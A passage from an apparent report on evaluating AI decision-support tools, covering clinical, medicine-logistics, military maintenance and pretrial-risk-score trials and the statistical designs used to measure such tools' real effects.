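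In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) found 31 randomised trials in heart and stroke care, of which 22 had a positive result on their primary endpoint. Only three trials used a hard clinical event as that endpoint, and all three were positive. Two were the Taiwanese trial and the Chinese trial of decision support in stroke care. In the third, AI guided doctors as they destroyed small areas of heart tissue to treat an irregular heartbeat, which came back much less often over the following year. Three trials are too few to show that AI usually helps when researchers measure patient outcomes, particularly as journals may be more willing to publish positive results.

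Ong and colleagues also pooled three trials of software that reads medical images and supports treatment decisions. Major events such as heart attacks were 26% less common with the software, or about 11 fewer per 1,000 patients. But the Chinese stroke trial supplied 21,603 of the 23,218 patients, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that trial's result. The pooled result was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out any one trial, and they rated the evidence as low certainty.

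*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Only five tested AI, and the others tested conventional decision support. In eight trials, the decision support improved at least one process measure, such as how closely staff followed a protocol. Two of the ten reported fewer deaths, one with a sepsis prediction model and the other with an early-warning system.

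The internal medicine review found a similar pattern across nine studies. Four reported fewer deaths, but three were the non-randomised American studies and the fourth was the Taiwanese trial. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for care processes and low for patients' health. They suggest that an alert's benefit depends as much on who receives it and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy.

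*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies of AI tools in primary care published by the end of 2025. One before-and-after study reported that the success rate of treatment for urinary tract infections rose from 75% to 80% with the tool, but the reviewers rated the study at serious risk of bias. In a randomised trial, software that searched medical records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses when clinics used it alone. When clinics also had patients fill in a questionnaire, diagnoses rose from 12.4% to 15.4%, so the patients' answers may have mattered more than the software.

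Two of the ten studies were randomised trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, one in childhood asthma and the other in muscle and joint pain. Neither showed a benefit from AI, and in the pain trial, patients who received usual care did better on one measure of how well they could function. The Kenyan trial, which came out too late for the review, also showed no clear benefit.

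## Do logistics tools get supplies where they are needed?

Decision aids should be easiest to judge by their outcomes in logistics, because organisations already record most of what matters. Clinics count the medicine on their shelves, shops know the profit on every item, and air forces log which aircraft can fly. The results also come quickly, since a clinic that gets too little medicine runs out within weeks. But few organisations have compared these records with and without a tool. The best comparison comes from Sierra Leone, where patients appear to have received more medicine after the government adopted a forecasting tool. The US military has far less evidence for its own logistics tools.

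### Dividing scarce medicines in Sierra Leone

Since 2010 Sierra Leone has offered free care to pregnant women and to children under five. Foreign donors supply most of the medicines, and a government agency sends them to clinics once a quarter. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* that agency officials estimated about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Some clinics ran out while others had more than they could use, and much of the surplus expired or went to waste. Dividing the same stock better could therefore help patients.

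The agency used to plan with an Excel tool that assumed each clinic would need its average for the previous three months. That method misses seasonal changes, such as the rise in malaria during the rains. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania worked with the government to build a replacement that first forecasts each clinic's demand for each product, then chooses how much to send. It looks for the amounts that minimise expected unmet demand:

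Σ E[max(Dₙ − sₙ − aₙ, 0)]

Here Dₙ is the uncertain demand at clinic n, sₙ is the stock the clinic already has, and aₙ is the amount the agency sends. The total sent can't exceed the central stock. Because of the "max", a surplus at one clinic does not cancel out a shortage at another.

When the researchers prepared the first allocation, they had at most 37 monthly records for each product at each clinic, and many were missing or unreliable. They trained the model on all clinics together, so that seasonal patterns in clinics with good records could improve the forecasts for similar clinics with poor ones. Where records were worst, they adjusted the forecast towards a simple estimate based on how many women and children lived nearby.

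### Training a forecast for the decision

Developers usually train a forecast to minimize its average error, weighting errors at all clinics equally. But an error affects patients only if it changes what the agency sends.

Suppose the agency has 100 boxes of a medicine to divide between two clinics. Clinic A has none and will need 100. Clinic B has 60 and will need 60.

| | Stock on hand | Actual need | Forecast 1 | Boxes sent | Shortage | Forecast 2 | Boxes sent | Shortage |
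|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Clinic B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total error | | | 20 | | | 40 | | |

Forecast 1 is more accurate, with a total error of 20 boxes compared with 40 for Forecast 2. However, using it leaves Clinic A ten boxes short because ten boxes go to a clinic that doesn't need them. Forecast 2 is very wrong about Clinic B, but this does no harm because Clinic B has enough stock whether it needs 20 boxes or 60.

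Training for the decision means giving more weight to errors that would cause shortages. The researchers trained an ordinary forecast and used it to make a provisional allocation. They then checked which clinics would run short of which products, gave those cases more weight, and retrained the forecast. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) proposed this approach before anyone used it to send out medicine.

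In a test on past data that the model had not seen, decision training cut simulated unmet demand by 5% compared with ordinary training. The whole system cut it by 98% compared with the Excel tool, but by only 27% compared with a simple rule that divides stock in proportion to the number of women and children in each area. The simple rule would therefore have removed about 97% of the Excel tool's simulated shortage. The system was still the best option, and it cost little to run, but most of the improvement seems to have come from abandoning the Excel tool's method. No district tried the simple rule in practice.

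The simulated gain was also much larger than the real gain researchers later found. If 42% of demand was unmet, meeting nearly all of it would have raised consumption by about 70%.

### What changed in the districts that used the tool

In May 2023 the government began using the tool for 36 products in five randomly chosen districts out of 16. The other 11 kept the old method. Officials had already fixed the total supply for those 11, so the tool could not take stock from them. The rest of the country adopted the tool the following quarter, making this a brief staggered rollout comparison.

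Chung and colleagues compared 312 clinics in the five districts with 746 in the others. They gave more weight to comparison clinics whose earlier consumption trends were similar to those of the clinics with the tool. Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19%, and the published standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 34%.

Other methods gave similar estimates. A simpler comparison of the change in each group gave 21%, and comparing nearby clinics on opposite sides of a district border gave 21% to 30%. Comparing the 36 products with others that the government still allocated the old way gave 18%. This last comparison matters most because it doesn't depend only on the five districts.

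The range probably understates the uncertainty, because the calculation appears to treat the clinics as independent units when the government randomised only 16 districts. An early delivery to a district, or an outbreak there, would affect all its clinics at once. The people who built the tool also ran the evaluation, though they declared no competing interests.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Tablets and syringes come in different units, so the researchers measured each clinic's consumption in standard deviations, a common scale based on how much clinics differ from one another. They found an effect of 0.116 standard deviations, which they converted to a 19% increase. For districts that followed the tool fully, they estimated an almost identical effect of 0.115 but converted it by another method, which gave 37%. Patients probably got more medicine, but the 19%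 is not an exact measure of how many more tablets they received.

### Consumption as a measure of access

Clinics don't record patients who leave without medicine, so the researchers couldn't measure unmet demand directly and measured consumption instead. Total demand equals consumption plus unmet demand, so if the tool doesn't change total demand, each extra unit consumed reduces unmet demand by one unit.

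This fails if clinics with more stock give medicine to people who don't need it. The researchers looked for signs of that and of clinics with low stock holding medicine back. They found neither, but warn that monthly totals can give only a rough answer. When they allowed for a possible bias of two percentage points, the estimated gain was still 16%.

Stock-outs, a more familiar measure, fell by 4.6%, which could be chance. Chung and colleagues argue that stock-outs make a poor target. A planner could keep their number down by sending nothing to the largest hospital. That would count as one stock-out per product, however many patients the hospital turned away. This is a good reason not to design the tool around stock-outs, but they still matter because a woman who needs a drug during labour cannot wait for the next delivery.

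Consumption is still an indirect measure of health. The average weights all 36 products equally, and 11 of them are supplies such as gloves, syringes and plastic envelopes for tablets. An increase in envelopes therefore counts as much as an increase in oxytocin, which prevents dangerous bleeding after childbirth.

The trial was too small to show whether fewer mothers died. Sierra Leone has 717 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. If the five districts had 20,000 births in three months, about 143 mothers would die at that rate, and the tool would have to prevent at least a quarter of those deaths for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

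The researchers instead estimated the health benefit from World Health Organization figures on the conditions each product treats. Their calculation implies about 69 extra years of healthy life a year across the country, at $5.24 each. They chose cautious values, so the real benefit may be much larger. But 69 years is roughly the healthy life lost when one young child dies, and the only cost they counted was the $30 monthly server fee. Including the cost of building the tool would raise the cost per year of healthy life considerably, though not enough to make the tool look expensive if the benefit lasts.

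### Who received more

The gains were concentrated in hospitals and larger health centres, where consumption rose by 36%. Consumption at smaller clinics rose by about 10%, though that could be due to chance. This pattern partly reflects the government's priorities. *Behind the Paper*, a researcher's account of the project, describes how the team wondered whether to favour rural clinics until field visits showed that small ones were often unreliable or closed, so patients had to travel to larger ones anyway.

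Magubane (2026), in *Transforming Healthcare Logistics With Low-Cost AI*, reports a 32% rise at clinics serving poorer and more remote people, but the study's figure is for "under-served" clinics, meaning those that had run out of at least one product since 2020. About three-quarters of the clinics met that definition, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the poorest gained. Rural clinics, a closer match for Magubane's description, gained 16% to 19%.

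If three-quarters of clinics gained more than the average, the remaining quarter probably gained little and may have received less than before. Those clinics had no recorded stock-outs, so the tool is meant to move some of their surplus elsewhere. An evaluator should still check whether they began to run out.

The tool also depends on having enough medicine to allocate. In the last quarter of 2023 the government made no allocation because donors had sent too little. The reported results don't include spoilage, although the tool sends stock that is close to expiring to busier clinics so that patients use it in time. The tool now supports the allocation of more than 70 products nationwide, so the remaining question is how well it works over years, not just one or two quarters.

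### Accuracy and fill rates elsewhere

The evidence from other supply chains is mostly weaker. Appezzato (2026), in *Inside Cencora's Approach to AI-Driven Demand Sensing*, describes how the drug wholesaler Cencora uses AI to notice changes in demand early, and reports forecasting gains of 10%. As the two-clinic example shows, better forecasts don't necessarily mean fewer shortages. A better figure to publish would be how often customers' orders went unfilled before and after Cencora introduced the tool, which the company presumably knows.

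Kenya's medical supplier reports that its order fill rate, the share of orders it fulfils, rose from about 40% in 2022 to more than 90%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The agency credits a redesign that included technology and data, but the redesign changed many things at once, and there is no comparison with what would have happened without it.

A fill rate can also improve without anyone getting more medicine. A clinic that needs 100 boxes, orders 100 and receives 40 has a fill rate of 40%. If its staff learn to order only 44 and still receive 40, the rate rises to 91%. Nothing suggests that this explains Kenya's improvement, and a rise that large probably reflects some real gain. The agency could show whether clinics received more by also publishing the quantities it delivered.

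### When people overrule the tool

Planners in Sierra Leone could change the tool's recommendations but rarely did. In one district they followed them exactly, and in the district that departed from them most, the amounts differed by only about 11% on the study's scale. Clinicians in Nairobi followed their tool far less closely. The Sierra Leone team trained the planners and kept the file format they were used to, which may have helped. The planners also had little reason to defend the old Excel tool, because district pharmacists had often distrusted its estimates and corrected them by hand.

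The Sierra Leone study had too few overrides to show whether people improved on the tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a tool's data-based recommendations. Letting them do so reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that established products have long sales histories, which software can use better than a person can. Newer products have little history, but a merchant may know about a new car model or a competitor's plans. The retailer could therefore do better by allowing overrides on newer products and restricting them on older ones.

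An average also doesn't capture the value of catching rare but disastrous errors. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe unsupervised pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. If no such error happened during an experiment, human review would look like a pure expense. A company can keep most of the protection by having staff review only extreme recommendations, such as a 99% overnight price cut.

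The retail experiment could measure how human judgement affected profit because the company already recorded the profit on each item. Counting overrides alone would not have shown this, since a low override rate is good for mature products and bad for newer ones.

### Predicting when equipment will fail

Military maintenance has similar advantages. Units record when equipment breaks, how long repairs take and whether a vehicle or aircraft is ready to use. Predictive maintenance uses sensors and data analysis to estimate when a part will fail, so that crews can replace it beforehand. Without these estimates, crews replace parts on a fixed schedule or wait until something breaks.

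In 2002, the US Department of Defense told the military services to begin using predictive maintenance. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that they had made little progress until recently. They had run pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The department was spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapons.

Army and Navy staff described cases in which predictive maintenance might have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets. But the services generally had no measures for evaluating the results, and officials acknowledged that their examples came from limited experience. As with the intelligence agencies' lists of successes, nobody counted the forecasts that were wrong.

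GAO made 16 recommendations, and the services had implemented nine as of January 2026.

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one organisation in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write an implementation plan | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set measurable goals for evaluating results | Open | Open | Done | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

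The services have mostly finished organising, but only the Navy has completed its work on measurement. The Army expects to develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force planned to finish its measures by December 2025 but had given GAO no update by January 2026. This record is not unusually poor for the Pentagon. In a statement for fiscal year 2026, GAO counted nearly 200 recommendations on military readiness, more than 150 of which still needed action.

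The Navy now tracks planned and unplanned maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. It also has a dashboard and annual reporting. Maintenance hours measure work, while time between failures is closer to an outcome. The outcomes that matter most to a commander are the share of aircraft that can fly when needed and the number of accidents. A squadron might cut its repair hours and still have no more aircraft ready if it is waiting for parts.

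GAO reported that the services had only begun to let units order parts before the old ones broke. Until a unit can do that, its crew can use a correct forecast to see which part they will be short of, but not to order it in advance.

As with intelligence warnings, a successful prediction can look like a false alarm. If a crew replaces a gearbox because software predicts it will fail, the gearbox never fails in flight, whether or not the prediction was right. But the crew can take the old gearbox apart and check it for wear. If most of the removed parts are worn, the forecasts are probably good. If most are sound, the tool is wasting parts and labor, and each unnecessary replacement gives the crew another chance to make a mistake.

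### Ammunition: gains that nobody has measured

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to plan ammunition deliveries, so that Army artillery stays supplied as targeting speeds up. The extension does not exist yet, but they predict it would make planning faster and more flexible and require fewer people, possibly with gains as large as those claimed for targeting.

The proposal is plausible. Staff currently have to forecast how much ammunition each unit will use, find out what it has left, write an order and arrange transport through territory where the enemy may attack. Much of the information sits in separate spreadsheets and slides. Maven already holds the planned targets, so it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve. The proposal compares the delivery planning to the software that parcel companies use.

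Poor data could undermine both the tool and any evaluation of it. Units' supply reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, and the Army is working on a digital replacement. Sierra Leone's records had similar problems, so the researchers discarded entries in which the closing stock did not equal the opening stock plus deliveries minus the amounts dispensed. The Army could run the same check on shells, but it would first have to collect all of those figures in one place.

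A good test of a logistics tool would be the share of requested fire missions that units cancel or delay for lack of ammunition. If planning takes an hour instead of a day but the lorries are full or the road is blocked, that share won't change. Evaluators would also need to count soldiers killed or wounded on resupply runs, since quicker planning may put more convoys on dangerous roads.

Even a count of cancelled missions would understate the shortage, because a battery that knows it is low on shells may stop asking for missions. The Army would also have to record the missions that commanders wanted but did not request, which is difficult in combat. The shortage would be easier to measure in a large exercise, where umpires could give every unit the same targets and count how many each one had the ammunition to fire at.

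## How can a tool's effect be separated from everything else?

Researchers can never observe what would have happened without the tool, so they have to compare its results with something else, and their choice of comparison can change the verdict. Many hospitals use software that warns doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarises 13 earlier studies of such alerts. Seven of the ten non-randomised studies reported that patients did better with alerts. The three randomised trials were less favourable, and two of them suggested that alerts harmed some groups of patients. The alerts and hospitals also differed between studies, but we would expect this pattern if weak comparisons make tools look better than they are.

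In the strongest designs, researchers choose at random who gets the tool. Organisations that can't allow this have other options, but each relies on further assumptions.

### Randomising the advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, be arrested for a new crime or be arrested for a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore.

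*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a score meant to inform a court commissioner's decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score for every eligible case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see which number came next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

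This experiment tested the advice, not the model. To test the model, researchers would compare its scores with what the arrested people later did. Randomising whether the commissioner saw the score let the researchers test whether seeing it changed decisions and outcomes. Even an accurate score might change neither, since the commissioner also reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes hears about the person's job and family.

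*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The score changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the group with scores were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, violent crime and days in jail did not clearly change either.

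Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently because of cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have done little, because the bail decisions it was meant to guide rarely change what people do.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, argue that this is a general weakness of risk scores, which predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. Some people will be arrested again whether or not they have to post bail, and others only if they don't have to. A risk score can rank both groups equally, although requiring bail prevents a new arrest only in the second.

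Randomising cases assumes that the advice in one case doesn't affect any other. Commissioners who see the score in half their cases may learn from it and judge the other half differently, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how the estimate depends on the way scored cases are spread among judges.

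The same person could also have a score in one Dane County case and none in the next. The sister trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, avoided this by randomising defendants, so each person stayed in the same group. Judges there required no cash bail in about 18% of cases without the score and 24% with it. The PSA was generally more lenient than Utah's judges, but in Dane County it was usually harsher than the commissioner when the two disagreed. The same tool can therefore push decisions in opposite directions, depending on who receives it.

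Dane County stopped randomizing the use of the PSA, a pretrial risk score, four years before the final report on the trial. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that commissioners would get the score in every eligible case from 3 January 2020.

### Randomising places and dates

A cluster trial randomises whole wards, hospitals or police districts. Each team either has the tool or doesn't, which largely prevents staff from applying what they learn from the tool to the comparison cases. The design assumes that the units don't influence one another and that there are enough of them for chance to even out their differences. With six districts, as in Shreveport's policing trial, one unusual district can decide the result. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues,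 2015) recommends matching or grouping similar units before randomising when there are few. A cluster trial can also mislead if the tool changes who gets counted, as when a sepsis alert leads doctors to diagnose milder cases.

A stepped-wedge trial, such as the one at the Houston stroke hospitals, randomises the order in which units get the tool. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls the design a valid option when phased introduction is inevitable, and better than most non-randomised evaluations. Many organisations already introduce software site by site, so randomising the order adds little work.

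When hospitals adopt a tool in stages, the data without the tool come from earlier dates, on average, than the data with it. Suppose four hospitals switch one at a time over five quarters, and the death rate is falling by half a percentage point a quarter everywhere for unrelated reasons. The average observation with the tool comes two quarters after the average observation without it. If researchers ignore the dates, a tool with no effect will appear to cut the death rate by one percentage point. Nickless, Voysey and Yu (2015) give the same warning about general drives to improve a service in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis*.

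Researchers can adjust for time, but they have to get the trend right. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, consider stepped-wedge trials more prone to bias than ordinary cluster trials for this reason, especially when the units are few and dissimilar. Sudden events are harder to adjust for than steady trends. COVID-19 arrived during an Australian trial of care after brain injury that moved eight hospitals to a new service in steps. According to *Process evaluation of a randomised controlled trial intervention*, 94% of the comparison patients had joined before the pandemic, while 84% of those who got the new service joined after restrictions began. With so little overlap, the trial could hardly separate the service's effect from the pandemic's.

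The safest analysis compares units with and without the tool in the same month. This requires several units with the tool and several without it at the same time, so a trial that introduces the tool to hospitals in two or three large groups may be easier to interpret than one that introduces it to them one at a time.

### Running the tool silently

An organisation can run a tool on every case but hide its output from staff in some of them, so it knows which comparison cases would have triggered an alert. In Li and colleagues' trial at a hospital in Nanjing, the system detected possible kidney injury and then, at random, either messaged the patient's doctors or sent no message.

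The alerts changed how doctors treated patients. Among the 2,208 patients analysed, 83% of those whose doctors got an alert received new intravenous fluids within two days, compared with 62% of those whose doctors did not. Only 5% of the alert group were given anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, compared with 11% of the others. But kidney function was no better in the alert group, and 38.2% of them died within 90 days, compared with 37.5% of the others.

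The tool's output must stay hidden in the silent cases, and those cases must be chosen at random. A hospital that runs a tool silently for six months and then switches it on for everybody has only a before-and-after comparison. Excluding patients after randomisation can also bias the results. In the trial of the Nanjing system, researchers randomised 4,536 patients but excluded more than half, mostly because the software had flagged people who did not meet the trial's criteria. This is harmless if both groups lost the same kinds of patients, but one condition for staying in was a timely alert, which is harder to apply to patients whose doctors received none.

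Hiding a warning can also be dangerous, as the death of a young patient in the Nairobi study suggests. A hospital could decide in advance to show every alert above a very high level of urgency and randomise whether the rest are shown. The trial would then not measure the effect of the most urgent alerts, but people doubt the value of those alerts least.

If staff cannot see a tool's output, researchers can measure how well the model performs but not how its advice affects staff. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and clinicians at the study centre could not see the AI's output while researchers checked its performance. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that running a tool silently in this way can test accuracy and technical reliability, but cannot directly show that pathologists save time.

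### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Some organisations won't hide any of a tool's alerts to create a comparison group. If the tool sends an alert only above a fixed score, researchers can instead compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, since a patient who scores 50 is much like one who scores 49.

Suppose the alert starts at a score of 50, and each extra point raises the risk of death by half a percentage point. If 10% of patients who score 49 die, then 10.5% of those who score 50 would be expected to die without an alert. If only 9.5% of them die, the best estimate is that the alert cut the death rate by one percentage point.

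The method works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. It fails if hospital policy also sends everybody who scores 50 to a specialist, or if staff can move a borderline patient over the threshold by re-entering a measurement. An unusually large number of cases just above the threshold is a sign that staff are doing this. The method also measures the effect only for borderline cases. A tool could do nothing for patients who score 50 and save many who score 90, or the reverse. Because the method uses only a small part of the data, it needs a very large organisation or a long period of data collection.

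### Comparing places that adopt at different times

When a tool is introduced gradually without a lottery, researchers can compare places that already have it with places that don't have it yet. Studies of Chicago's gunshot sensors and of an American alert for deteriorating hospital patients used this method, called a staggered rollout comparison. It is the most practical of these designs because researchers can do it entirely with existing records.

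A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that, without the tool, outcomes would have moved in parallel in the places that adopted it and the places that didn't, though not necessarily at the same level. Researchers can check whether outcomes moved in parallel before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption fails if places adopt the tool because things are getting worse, or at the same time as another change. In Somalia, for example, the US military began using Maven in the same year that Washington loosened the rules for strikes.

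Researchers can also get misleading results by comparing later adopters with earlier ones. Suppose a tool prevents 10 burglaries a month in its first year in a district and 20 in its second. District A adopts it a year before District B. When B adopts it, B's burglaries fall by 10 a month, but A's fall by another 10 over the same period. Comparing the two changes gives an estimated effect of zero, although the tool worked in both districts. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing B only with districts that have not yet adopted the tool.

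### Why outcome studies are so large

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, when the outcome either happens or doesn't, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in each group. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, meaning that a tool with no effect would appear to have one 1 time in 20. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, the usual target for the chance of detecting a real effect. The first bracket squared is then about 7.85.

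If a tool cuts deaths from 10% to 9%, the second bracket is 0.09 + 0.0819 = 0.1719 and the squared difference is 0.0001. The study needs 7.85 × 0.1719 / 0.0001, or about 13,500 people in each group. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the size of the study.

A study of delays needs far fewer people than a study of deaths. For a measure such as minutes of delay, the number of people needed per group is n = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)². If the average delay is 60 minutes, the standard deviation is 60 and a tool halves the average, then n = 2 × 7.85 × (60/30)², or about 63. A hospital could finish that study in weeks, while the study of deaths might take years.

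Cluster trials need more people than trials that randomize individual patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity and is zero when patients in one hospital are no more alike than patients in different ones. The required number of people is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per cluster. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 2.99, which raises the required number from 13,500 to about 40,400.

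| Deaths without the tool | Deaths with the tool | People per group, randomised singly | People per group, in clusters of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 40,300 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 | 442,000 |

If a researcher ignores a correlation as small as 0.01 within clusters and enrolls 13,500 people per group in clusters of 200, the trial will have about a 37% chance of detecting the effect instead of 80%. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* found that only 59 of 85 reports of stepped-wedge trials had allowed for clustering in their sample size. Martin, Taljaard and colleagues (2016) point out in *Systematic review finds major deficiencies in sample size methodology and reporting* that these trials also need to allow for time trends.

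Adding patients from the same hospitals increases statistical power less and less. If outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.01, an ordinary cluster trial needs at least 135 hospitals per group to detect a fall from 10% to 9%, however many patients each one enrols. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier record can reduce the number of hospitals needed, which is one reason to use a stepped-wedge design.

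The Dane County trial was probably too small to detect a realistic effect on crime. With roughly 4,700 cases, it could reliably detect only a change of at least about 3.6 percentage points in new arrests. If the score led commissioners to require bail from an extra 13 people in every 100, and bail deterred 5% of them, it would prevent less than one arrest per 100 people. Detecting that would take about 73,000 people per group. The data show that the PSA had no large effect in either direction, but not that it "simply had no effect", as Griffin and colleagues conclude.

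A large sample does not make up for a poor comparison. *Artificial intelligence and predictive models for early detection of acute kidney injury* describes a study at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in which the death rate among patients with kidney injury fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after the center introduced a decision support system. The study included 64,512 such patients, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But other improvements in care over the three years, or doctors diagnosing milder cases, could explain the fall.

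### Outcomes that appear only after a decision

Often the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. If a commissioner requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature alone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem in child protection, where outcomes are known only for reports that hotline staff decide to investigate.

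A model trained on such records estimates the risk among people whom somebody had already selected, not among everyone, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

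Randomising which cases come with the tool's advice solves much of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) count two kinds of mistake: releasing somebody on a signature who is then arrested again, and requiring bail from somebody who would not have been. The second kind can't be observed directly. But because the cases were split at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released. If commissioners release more of those people in one group, they must be requiring needless bail from correspondingly fewer.

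| First 1,891 Dane County cases | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, arrested again | 22.4% | 21.3% | 1.1 points lower |
| Released on a signature, not arrested | 52.4% | 53.1% | 0.7 points higher |
| Needless bail | Unknown | Unknown | 0.7 points lower |

The first two rows are calculated from the interim counts that Imai, Jiang and colleagues published, and the last row follows from the one above it. Mistakes of both kinds together fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement.

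The calculation assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. This assumption would fail if arrestees learned their scores and changed their behaviour in response, which was possible in Dane County because defence lawyers could see the scores.

Judging the recommendation by itself is harder because nobody tested a court without a commissioner. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow. Within that range, automatically following the PSA's recommendation would have led to more needless bail than the commissioners' own decisions did.

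### Data that the tool has already shaped

A correct warning can look like a false alarm once people act on it, as happens in intelligence work and aircraft maintenance. The resulting records can also mislead developers who use them to retrain the tool. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of test results, and 30 of them would die without early treatment. The tool sends alerts, doctors treat all 100, and only ten die. If the developers retrain the tool on those records, it will learn that the pattern carries a 10% risk and may stop sending alerts for it. Thirty of the next 100 patients could then die.

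Police data can mislead in the opposite direction. If a forecast sends officers to a street, they will notice more drug offences there, and the extra arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that earlier decisions hide or alter outcomes in many fields, especially where staff screen people in or out.

The best remedy is to withhold the tool's output in a small random share of cases and use those cases to judge and retrain it. In the hospital example, withholding the alert in five of every 100 cases would lead to about one extra death, so a hospital that knew the alert worked would need a strong reason to do this. Where withholding output is unacceptable, the organisation can record every alert and treatment so that analysts can at least separate treated patients from untreated ones. Police can judge forecasts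 by the crimes that victims report, since those depend less on where officers are.

### Software that changes during the study

Vendors update models, and hospitals adjust thresholds and messages. If the cases with and without the tool come from the same dates, an update does not bias the comparison, but the result averages the effects of different versions. Suppose the first version has no effect and the second, introduced halfway through the trial, lowers the death rate by two percentage points. The measured reduction will be about one point, which is not the effect of either version. The problem is worse in a stepped-wedge trial, because the last hospitals to start using the tool use only the newest version.

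In a short trial, the simplest solution is usually to ask the vendor to freeze the software until the trial ends. In a long trial, a freeze may mean testing a product that nobody will still want, so researchers can instead record which version handled each case and randomise each major update against its predecessor. That comparison tends to need more people than the original trial, because the difference between two versions is usually smaller than the difference between having a tool and having none. For minor updates, researchers may have to rely on process measures.

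### When the event is too rare

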